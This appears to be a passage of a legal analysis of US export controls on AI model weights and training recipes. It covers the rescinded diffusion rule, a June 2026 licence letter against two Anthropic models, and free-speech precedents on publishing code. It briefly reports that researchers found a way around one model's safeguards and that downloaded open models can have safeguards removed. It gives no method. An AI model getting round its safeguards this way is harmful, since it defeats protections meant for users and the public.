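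Note 2 was meant to exempt closed models that were less capable than the best published one. Under the note, the entry did not control any closed model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a reason to divert a closed model when a more powerful one was free to download.

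In the preamble, BIS described these exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open model, but the test in Note 2 was the number of operations used in training. A company with excellent private methods could therefore have trained a model that beat every published one while staying below the threshold, and a company that wasted computing power could have needed a licence for a mediocre model.

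The figure could rise when someone published a better model, but it was not supposed to fall when someone published a more efficient way to train models. Otherwise, a closed model could have lost its exemption because of an academic paper. An exporter could use official guidance, if there was any, to determine whether a model was exempt, or ask BIS to classify it.

Note 2 applied regardless of who had published the best model, so a sufficiently capable model released by a Chinese laboratory could have exempted some American companies' closed models from the licence requirement.

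### Training a published model further in private

Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and no published method could match it with fewer. The Note 2 figure is then 9 × 10²⁵. A quarter of that is 2.25 × 10²⁵, which is less than 2.5 × 10²⁵, so a firm may add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in private.

If the firm adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶. The new model exceeds the entry's threshold, but Note 1 exempts it.

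If the firm adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and Note 1 no longer helps. Neither does Note 2, because the total is more than 9 × 10²⁵. The firm now needs a licence or the licence exception to send the weights abroad, although it would need neither if it published them.

The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but the control list says 2.5 × 10²⁵. The control list was the binding text, so 2.5 × 10²⁵ was the limit. It is also exactly a quarter of the entry's 10²⁶ threshold, which suggests that the preamble's number was a mistake. The two versions would have given different answers for a firm that added 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations:

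| Private training added | Total operations | Control list text | Preamble's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.14 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

In the middle row, the preamble's limit would be 2.25 × 10²⁵, because a quarter of the Note 2 figure is higher than 2 × 10²⁵.

The limit on further training mattered only if the total reached 10²⁶ operations. A firm could add 5 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model trained with 10²⁵, because the total would be 6 × 10²⁵. The limit would also have grown as open models improved. With a Note 2 figure of 4 × 10²⁶, a firm could have added 10²⁶ operations in private.

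A separate condition for BIS-certified data centres also used a 25 per cent figure, but calculated it as a share of the original model's training operations. This condition restricted where and for whom a data centre could fine-tune a covered model, and did not affect whether the weights were controlled.

### Why BIS spared open weights

When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less computing power and partly because closed developers had better private algorithms. Exempting open weights therefore seemed unlikely to weaken the controls much.

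BIS also saw benefits in open weights. Small research groups could study the models' safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and governments could assess the risks for themselves. Small companies could build products, such as translation applications, that the leading AI laboratories lacked the expertise to make.

BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep monitoring open models. The first part of its reasoning depends on a gap between open and closed models, which might close. The benefits to researchers and small companies don't depend on that gap. If an open model had become dangerous enough for the risks to outweigh the benefits, BIS would have had to delete Note 1 and also narrow the definition of "published" to control it, as it did for some encryption software and printable gun files.

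### What the rule did with training methods

The rule added no licence requirement for a model's architecture, training code or recipe. BIS thought an adversary with these would still need thousands of advanced chips to train an advanced model, whereas an adversary with the weights could use the model immediately.

BIS also recognized that "proprietary algorithmic advances" let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power, but it left those methods classified as EAR99. A laboratory that applied for a licence to send covered weights to a company in São Paulo would have faced a presumption of denial, but it could ordinarily have sent the same company the full unpublished training recipe without a licence.

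The rule did mention private training methods in supplement no. 10 to part 748, its guidelines for data centres that BIS had certified as "validated end users". Certification let a data centre receive large numbers of advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, its operator had to protect advanced model weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". According to the text in AGORA, the operator had to give this information the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability under a federal security standard. An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year.

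The same security paragraph applied to facilities that stored covered weights under the licence exception. A London data centre storing an American laboratory's weights would therefore have had to protect proprietary training techniques too.

These were security duties for data centres. Operators would have had to protect a customer's training recipe from theft, but the customer could still have emailed it to a contractor in Warsaw. BIS did not define "proprietary techniques", so operators would have had to decide which files qualified. An operator that broke the guidelines could have lost its certification or its access to chips.

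The supplement ended by stating that nothing in the guidelines applied to or prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The owner of a certified data centre could therefore publish its own model despite the duty to keep the weights confidential. The word "intentional" presumably excluded leaks, so an operator whose weights were stolen could not have excused its poor security because the weights were now public.

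The exemption did not mention techniques. A paper describing a new way to reward a model contains no weights, and may contain no data or code either. A strict reader could have argued that the duty of confidentiality prevented a certified company from publishing such a paper. BIS seems unlikely to have meant this, since it let the same company publish the code that carried out the technique. The company could also have replied that a method it had chosen to publish was no longer proprietary.

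### Criticisms of the control on weights

The entry used the number of training operations to estimate how dangerous a model might be. BIS called this a "reasonable proxy" and cited a general consensus that more computing power improves performance when the model's architecture is fixed. But architectures and training methods keep changing, and better ones let a company build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

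A company that used private methods to train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would not have needed a licence under 4E091. The special rule on generated data could have put the model above the threshold, but only if more than 10 per cent of the training operations had used unpublished, model-generated data.

BIS had anticipated part of the problem and wrote that it would consider better measures of capability as they became available. It could also have lowered the threshold, but it did not start lower because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. That was sensible in January 2025, but the reasoning does not apply to a new model that reaches the frontier with fewer operations. A lower threshold would have covered some of these models, but also older and weaker ones unless Note 2 exempted them.

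Another weakness was that the rule could require a licence to share weights privately but not to publish them. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian hospital group could have posted them for everyone, including Chinese military laboratories. In practice, few companies would give away their most valuable product to satisfy one customer, and BIS observed that developers kept their most advanced weights closely held. But they did so out of commercial interest, and a company that earned its money from chips or advertising might have had less reason to keep its weights private.

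The Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Those protests concerned the whole rule, and its chip limits affected far more companies than 4E091, the control on weights, did. But that control could have caused similar resentment. Poland, a NATO ally, was not on the list of partners, so a company based in Warsaw would have faced the same presumption of denial as the Brazilian hospital group.

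BIS could answer that the paperwork would have been modest. It expected the whole rule, including the chip controls, to add about 800 submissions, and very few companies had models large enough for 4E091. But a foreign company might object more to needing American permission to sell its own model than to the paperwork.

### Rescission in two stages

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

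The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after the announcement. During that time, the control list still included 4E091 and its worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had said it would not enforce. Parts of the diffusion rule had also written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether those parts were still valid.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its controls on remote computing, and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. The rescission removed 4E091, so the foreign direct product rule for weights no longer applies to anything. It also removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and several of the licence exceptions.

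BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule, both of which concern chips. Under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, foreign-made chips that meet its conditions are still subject to the EAR wherever they are going. The licence exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing still lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive advanced chips and related technology to develop, produce or store such items, but not to train AI models.

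## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic show?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models with a private letter, while the unenforced entry for model weights was still on the control list. The letter led Anthropic to cut off remote use for everyone, although the diffusion rule had put no new limits on remote use. The department withdrew the letter eighteen days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

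### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

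Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models kept working. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the new models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that the company's engagement with the government had "yielded significant progress", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the 12 June requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

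### Two accounts of the risk

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much that mattered.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports both this account and the company's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model.

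Anthropic called the finding narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it wrote that other public models had the same level of capability and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models had matched the results. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

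The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this particular weakness, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. But the government had reason to worry about a larger failure of the safeguards. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled human security experts", and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model.

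### How a letter creates a licence requirement

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50. The first is the military-intelligence rule, which allows BIS to send an is-informed letter.

Section 744.22 covers even EAR99 items, so BIS could require a licence for AI models without a control-list entry for them. It had to find an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence in one of the listed countries, and then notify Anthropic, which needed a licence from the moment it was notified.

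BIS does not have to propose such a requirement publicly or invite comments. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. The requirement would have lasted until BIS revised or rescinded it.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip and chipmaking exports to particular customers in China, often before it publishes a broader rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said that using a letter was not new, but called this one's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

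A worldwide requirement is hard to justify under section 744.22, which is about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to draft a contract has little to do with that concern. The government's best answer probably rests on the word "diversion". If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, a Chinese intelligence officer could have used the model through an account in Canada. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide requirement for almost any online product with a military use. Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the reported capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a military-intelligence risk, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

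Section 4817, the law on emerging technologies, is not limited to those countries, and it lets Commerce impose interim controls. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had first gone through the section's public comment process. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for comments. The House members could reply that the section gives Commerce power only over technologies that agencies have already identified.

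BIS could instead have written a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary series of control-list entries, where BIS once placed software for analysing geospatial imagery. An entry there would have set technical thresholds for every developer. The letter gave Anthropic's competitors no way to judge whether they might receive one too.

In August, five senators asked the administration how a company can rebut or appeal such a decision. In their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they warned that customers may choose Chinese models if access to American ones can disappear without notice. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise is evidence of what investors expected, but customers may have behaved differently.

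BIS can use an is-informed letter to require a licence for an export, but not to turn something else into an export. Lutnick's letter restricted sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign persons. If answering a prompt does neither, Anthropic could have left the chatbot running and still complied. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Few companies would risk prosecution to test that reading on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

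### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Export controls apply most easily to the weights. Anthropic would probably have needed a licence before its foreign engineers could work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that this requirement could have kept out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. It would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

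Under the EAR, a release has to reveal technology or source code. An ordinary Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website when the letter arrived.

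BIS can change its advice, but the new advice would still have to fit the definition of a release. Its November 2026 rule gives no sign of a change, because it controls chip shipments to certain data centres and does not treat renting out their computing power as an export.

The essay also compares a hosted model with object code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from it. It would be odd to restrict a user who receives only answers more than one who receives the whole program. This comparison helps Anthropic with a foreign user in Chicago but not with one in Toronto, because sending object code to Canada is an ordinary export. For the user in Toronto, Anthropic can argue more simply that it never sent a copy of the model to Canada.

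The government's most interesting reply would rely on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories distill its models. If training on enough answers transfers much of a model's ability, the government could say that access to the answers amounts to access to the model.

One problem with the distillation argument is that potential access is not a release, and presumably very few of Fable 5's users were distilling anything. Another is that even a successful distiller ends up with a different model, whose weights it trained itself. BIS also knew about distillation when it wrote the diffusion rule, and it still did not restrict remote use. If BIS rewrote its rules, the argument might support a licence requirement for a Chinese laboratory sending millions of prompts, but it does little to justify one for the Canadian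 lawyer.

### Are the answers themselves technology?

Rozenshtein suggests a way to avoid the problem of release. A model's answer may itself be information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, in which case the answer would count as technology. Suppose a user in Seoul asks a model how to manufacture a listed chip, and the answer contains a detailed, unpublished process. The user has received the answer, so there is no need to ask whether she has also received the model.

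This seems right but incomplete. A company cannot avoid the EAR by having a chatbot deliver a document that an engineer could not legally email. If a model repeated its developer's private training recipe to a foreign user, that would also be a release, though of EAR99 technology.

But the theory has to be applied to each answer separately. Most answers have nothing to do with a controlled item, and many of the rest repeat published information. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify a category of answers or a controlled item that the answers might help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a user could get.

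To justify cutting off all foreign users on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. According to Rozenshtein, this was the factual question the two sides disagreed on.

### Was Fable 5 "published"?

The Harvard essay suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" because the section excludes widely disseminated software. Fable 5 was widely used, but the exclusion depends on whether the public can get the technology or software itself and pass it on without restriction.

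A closed model is not published merely because anyone can pay to use it. A journal subscriber receives the article and can tell anyone what is in it, whereas a Fable 5 subscriber receives only the model's answers. She can post those answers online, and they may then be published, but she has no copy of the model to share. The argument that Mythos 5 was published is even weaker, because Anthropic chose who could use it.

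The suggestion is stronger as a reply to the government's own theory. If prompting the model revealed its technology to the user, Anthropic had already revealed that technology to everyone who signed up. The government would have to explain why this access revealed enough to count as an export but too little to count as publication. It could point to any contract terms that barred users from sharing the technology.

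If Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download and share, they would have been outside the EAR under the ordinary definition, and section 744.22 could not have covered them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls it ironic that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions. This is a strange result for a security rule, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

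### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party.

Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That argument alone would not have been enough, because the government can issue an is-informed letter without a classification. Legion's claim that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA was more promising. ECRA authorises controls on exports, reexports and transfers, so the court would have had to decide whether cloud access is any of these.

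The court never ruled on that question because Legion dropped the case after access returned. Its law firm announced the dismissal on 31 July in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore make the same argument again, and another company can challenge it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle the matter first. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports.

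The House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), helps Anthropic's argument. The sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that under current law, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The bill is not conclusive, because another supporter said only that existing law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, and the government could argue that the bill would merely confirm a power BIS already has.

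Under the House text, remote access means that a foreign person uses a network to reach an item somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Someone in Toronto who prompts a model on a server in Virginia would seem to fit, if the model counts as an item. So would a foreign national in Chicago, because the definition does not require the user to be abroad.

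The Senate version is narrower, covering foreign use of rented computing infrastructure to reach items on the Commerce Control List, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*. A chatbot subscription does not obviously count as renting infrastructure, and the list no longer has an entry for model weights, so the Senate text would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic.

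The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate in early December to pass the export-control measures in that defence bill.

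### A letter about a training recipe

Suppose BIS sends an American laboratory an is-informed letter about its unpublished recipe for training coding models. The laboratory might need a licence that same day to share a recipe it could previously share freely. It would have a weaker case than Anthropic had, because the recipe is technology and anyone who reads it learns the method. Emailing it to Toronto is an export, and so is letting someone in Toronto open it on an American server, even without the Remote Access Security Act.

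The laboratory could still object that a worldwide requirement goes beyond section 744.22, or that BIS had no evidence of a military-intelligence risk. It would also find the letter harder to obey, because Anthropic could switch off a model but the laboratory's engineers would still know the recipe. A Chinese engineer who helped write the recipe would already know it, but if her colleagues later improved it, they would need a licence to tell her what they had changed.

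If the laboratory had posted the recipe a year earlier, the EAR would not cover it and BIS could not use the letter to stop people from sharing it, although General Prohibition Seven would still apply.

The government might be able to restrict releases without sending a letter. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models. A laboratory that wanted to publish a powerful training method might well hesitate after a call from an official, even if the EAR allowed publication.

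The hardest case is a letter that arrives the week before the laboratory plans to post a recipe. Section 734.7 has no exception for technology named in a letter, so on BIS's usual reading the laboratory could post the recipe without a licence, and posting it would end the licence requirement. But a letter that forbids release "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" appears to forbid posting on a public website, and a cautious laboratory would ask BIS first. If BIS refused, it would be stopping an American company from publishing, and the company could object under the First Amendment.

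## Can the government require a licence to publish?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, so a laboratory could go to court if BIS refused it permission to post a training recipe. Its case would be strong if the recipe were a written paper, weaker if it were a program that people mainly run, and weakest if the laboratory wanted to post model weights. No final appellate ruling decides whether the government can require an export licence for publishing code. In the cases that came closest, the government changed its rules or settled before a court gave a lasting answer.

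### How courts test a restriction on speech

A prior restraint restricts speech before it occurs, usually through a court order or a licensing rule. Requiring an export licence to post a paper would be a prior restraint, because the author would have to apply, wait and perhaps accept a refusal. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, since the public may never see what the government suppressed.

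Judge Jennifer Elrod collected the main tests for prior restraints in her dissent in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Fifth Circuit, 2017), a case about 3D-printable guns. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and wrote that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity. In a 1976 case, it asked how certain the danger was, whether other measures would work, and whether the restraint would prevent the harm. The Fifth Circuit has required proof that the speech "surely will result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

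Courts also choose how strictly to examine a restriction. They generally apply strict scrutiny when a rule depends on what someone is saying. The government must then show a compelling interest and a rule drawn as narrowly as possible, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny applies when the rule targets something else, such as the noise level at a concert. Many rules pass this test, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary.

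A licensing system must also have fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, to ban a film, to go to court and prove that it was unprotected. That court then had to rule promptly.

### The Justice Department's early doubts

In the 1970s, mathematicians outside the government began publishing important work on encryption, which the ITAR treated as a military technology. In a May 1978 memo to the White House science adviser, John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the ITAR were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private scientists and mathematicians to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. He thought a narrower system of review might be lawful if it had precise standards and procedural safeguards.

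His successor Theodore Olson returned to the subject in 1981, when the State Department was revising the ITAR. Olson thought the government could require a licence from someone helping a foreign enterprise to make or use arms, but not from a speaker with no connection to such an enterprise merely because a foreigner might hear the information and use it abroad.

The memos are legal advice and bind no court, but they are awkward for the government because its own lawyers distinguished between assisting a foreign arms maker and addressing the public. That distinction would protect an engineer who posts a general training paper, but not one who contracts to improve a foreign missile.

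### The hydrogen bomb article

The strongest precedent for stopping a technical publication is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design principles of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even if a private person works it out independently.

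Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against the magazine in March 1979. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He weighed the harm of wrongly delaying an article against the risk that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

While the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. The appeals court never decided whether the injunction was constitutional, so the ruling remains a trial judge's preliminary decision, which binds no other court.

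Judge Warren's reasoning would not transfer easily to AI training methods. Congress had specifically restricted nuclear weapons information and authorised injunctions to protect it, while ECRA gives BIS general authority over exports and has no comparable provision on AI papers. The government also had to persuade a judge before it got the injunction, whereas a licensing rule would require the author to persuade an agency. The reasoning would be more useful to the government against a paper on training a model to design a pathogen than against one on training a model to repair software.

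### Encryption source code

In the next dispute, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued after the government told him he needed a licence to publish the source code for an encryption algorithm.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind the federal trial courts in several states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that the rules were an invalid prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and lacked the safeguards from *Freedman*, such as a firm deadline for every decision.

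The panel first had to decide whether source code is expression. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) summarizes the panel's reasoning. Cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to let colleagues review their work, so the majority treated it as expressive in that field. The majority gave no view on object code. The dissenting judge thought encryption source code was a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics sometimes used it to explain what they had built.

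The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. A laboratory in San Francisco can cite Bernstein's arguments but can't rely on the 1999 opinion as binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to put encryption code on his website for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The court chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes a computer do something. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the old licensing rules or the amended ones were constitutional.

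Junger's victory was therefore narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech between programmers, but still upheld a ban on distributing it under intermediate scrutiny. The ban targeted the code's ability to decrypt a disc. The government would presumably defend a control on training code in the same way, by arguing that the control targets what the script can produce rather than what it teaches.

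### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to firearms, began posting files for printable guns in 2012, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told it to remove the files. The department considered that posting such files where foreigners could download them was an export under the ITAR and needed prior approval.

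Defense Distributed complied and asked for official rulings on whether the ITAR covered the files. The regulations provided for a preliminary response within ten working days. The department did not rule until 2015, a month after Defense Distributed sued, and found that some of the files were controlled. By then the original files were circulating on other websites, including The Pirate Bay.

In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), two of three Fifth Circuit judges upheld a trial judge's refusal to suspend the approval requirement while the case continued. They accepted that Defense Distributed had "very strong constitutional rights" at stake, but found that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in giving more weight to national security. They expressly declined to say whether the requirement was constitutional.

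The full court refused by nine votes to five to rehear the case. Judge Elrod, joined by three colleagues, dissented, objecting that the panel had let the government restrain speech just because it asserted a national security interest. Her criticism is persuasive, since a court can hardly weigh the harm to someone's rights without considering whether the government is violating them. But a dissent is not binding, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2018.

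The Trump administration settled in June 2018 without admitting liability, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case*. The government agreed to approve the files for unlimited public release and to change the ITAR so that it no longer controlled them. The State Department sent its approval on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and eleven more states soon joined them.

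In *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington struck down the approval and the accompanying temporary change to the ITAR. The government had argued for years that the files threatened national security, and the settlement contained no findings to explain why the government had changed its position. The ruling concerned administrative procedure, and neither it nor the settlement established whether the government could constitutionally control the files.

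The Commerce Department was due to take over control of the files in 2020, under BIS's exception for printable guns, but states obtained a court order blocking the transfer. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision. Again, the court did not decide the free speech question.

### The Third Circuit's test of 2026

The most important recent ruling on whether code is speech came in a separate case, which did not involve an export law. It concerned a New Jersey law against distributing code for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state. In February 2026 the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of it communicates ideas. The court rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because a program, unlike a score, can perform a purely functional task.

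The court told judges to consider five matters:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are.

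In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) asked the Supreme Court on Defense Distributed's behalf to hear the case. They argue that the Third Circuit considers a program's function too early. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the First Amendment covers code that communicates something from the start, and the code's function matters only when the court decides how much regulation to allow. They also report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's new test two weeks after the ruling and denied temporary relief to a website.

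New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the U.S. Supreme Court requested a response, which usually means that at least one justice is interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case. Even if it does, its ruling on New Jersey's law might have little bearing on export licences, where the government can claim a national security interest that New Jersey cannot.

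### A paper about a training method

Suppose BIS changed its rules so that a laboratory needed a licence to post anything about a powerful new method for training coding models. The laboratory wants to release a paper, a training script and the weights of a finished model.

The paper has the strongest protection. It consists of words, equations and graphs written for people to read, and it does nothing until a reader understands it and decides to act. No court would need the five-part test to recognize it as speech. BIS would also be restricting the paper because of its subject, so the laboratory could argue for strict scrutiny as well as the presumption against prior restraints.

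The government would have to show that publication would cause serious and immediate harm. That would be difficult because BIS itself reasoned in the diffusion rule that an adversary with a training method would still need thousands of advanced chips. It is hard to describe a danger as direct and immediate when it depends on a foreign laboratory obtaining chips, spending months on training and then misusing the result.

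A licence requirement that applied only to exports would still place a heavy burden on American readers and authors, though the government might argue that Americans could still read the paper. In practice, the laboratory could not post the paper on an ordinary website for anyone unless it screened every visitor. Such screening is possible, since Defense Distributed now screens its visitors and excludes people outside the United States. But a scientific paper that foreigners may not read cannot be published in an ordinary journal or discussed at an open conference.

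Courts often defer to the government on exports. Cremean expects them to uphold agencies' export decisions, and the Fifth Circuit's decision in Defense Distributed shows that national security can outweigh a speech claim early in a case. An author with a good case might therefore wait years to win it.

### Runnable training code

The script is harder because it both explains the method and carries it out. If the laboratory is in Ohio, the source code is speech under the Sixth Circuit's ruling, so the government must satisfy at least intermediate scrutiny. A laboratory in New Jersey must first show that its use of the code is expressive.

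A well-documented research script should meet that requirement. It is written in Python, which other researchers can read, and its comments explain the reason for each setting. People read it to check the paper's claims and adapt it for their own experiments. Given what happened to Defense Distributed, the laboratory should include those facts in its complaint. The laboratory would have more trouble with a compiled program that customers install and never inspect.

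Even if the script is speech, the government could argue that it is regulating the script's capacity to train a model. A court that accepted this would apply intermediate scrutiny, under which national security is an important interest. The laboratory could reply that a competent programmer can write a similar script from the published paper, so the restriction does little good. This reply is strong for a simple algorithm and weaker for a large training system that took fifty engineers a year to debug.

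Courts have also not settled whether the strict rules on prior restraint apply to functional code. The Ninth Circuit applied the *Freedman* safeguards to encryption software in the opinion it later withdrew. The Sixth Circuit never had to decide the question, and the Second Circuit was reviewing a ban with penalties, not a licence.

### Are weights speech?

Model weights are the hardest to fit into the case law because people don't write them line by line and can't read them as an argument.

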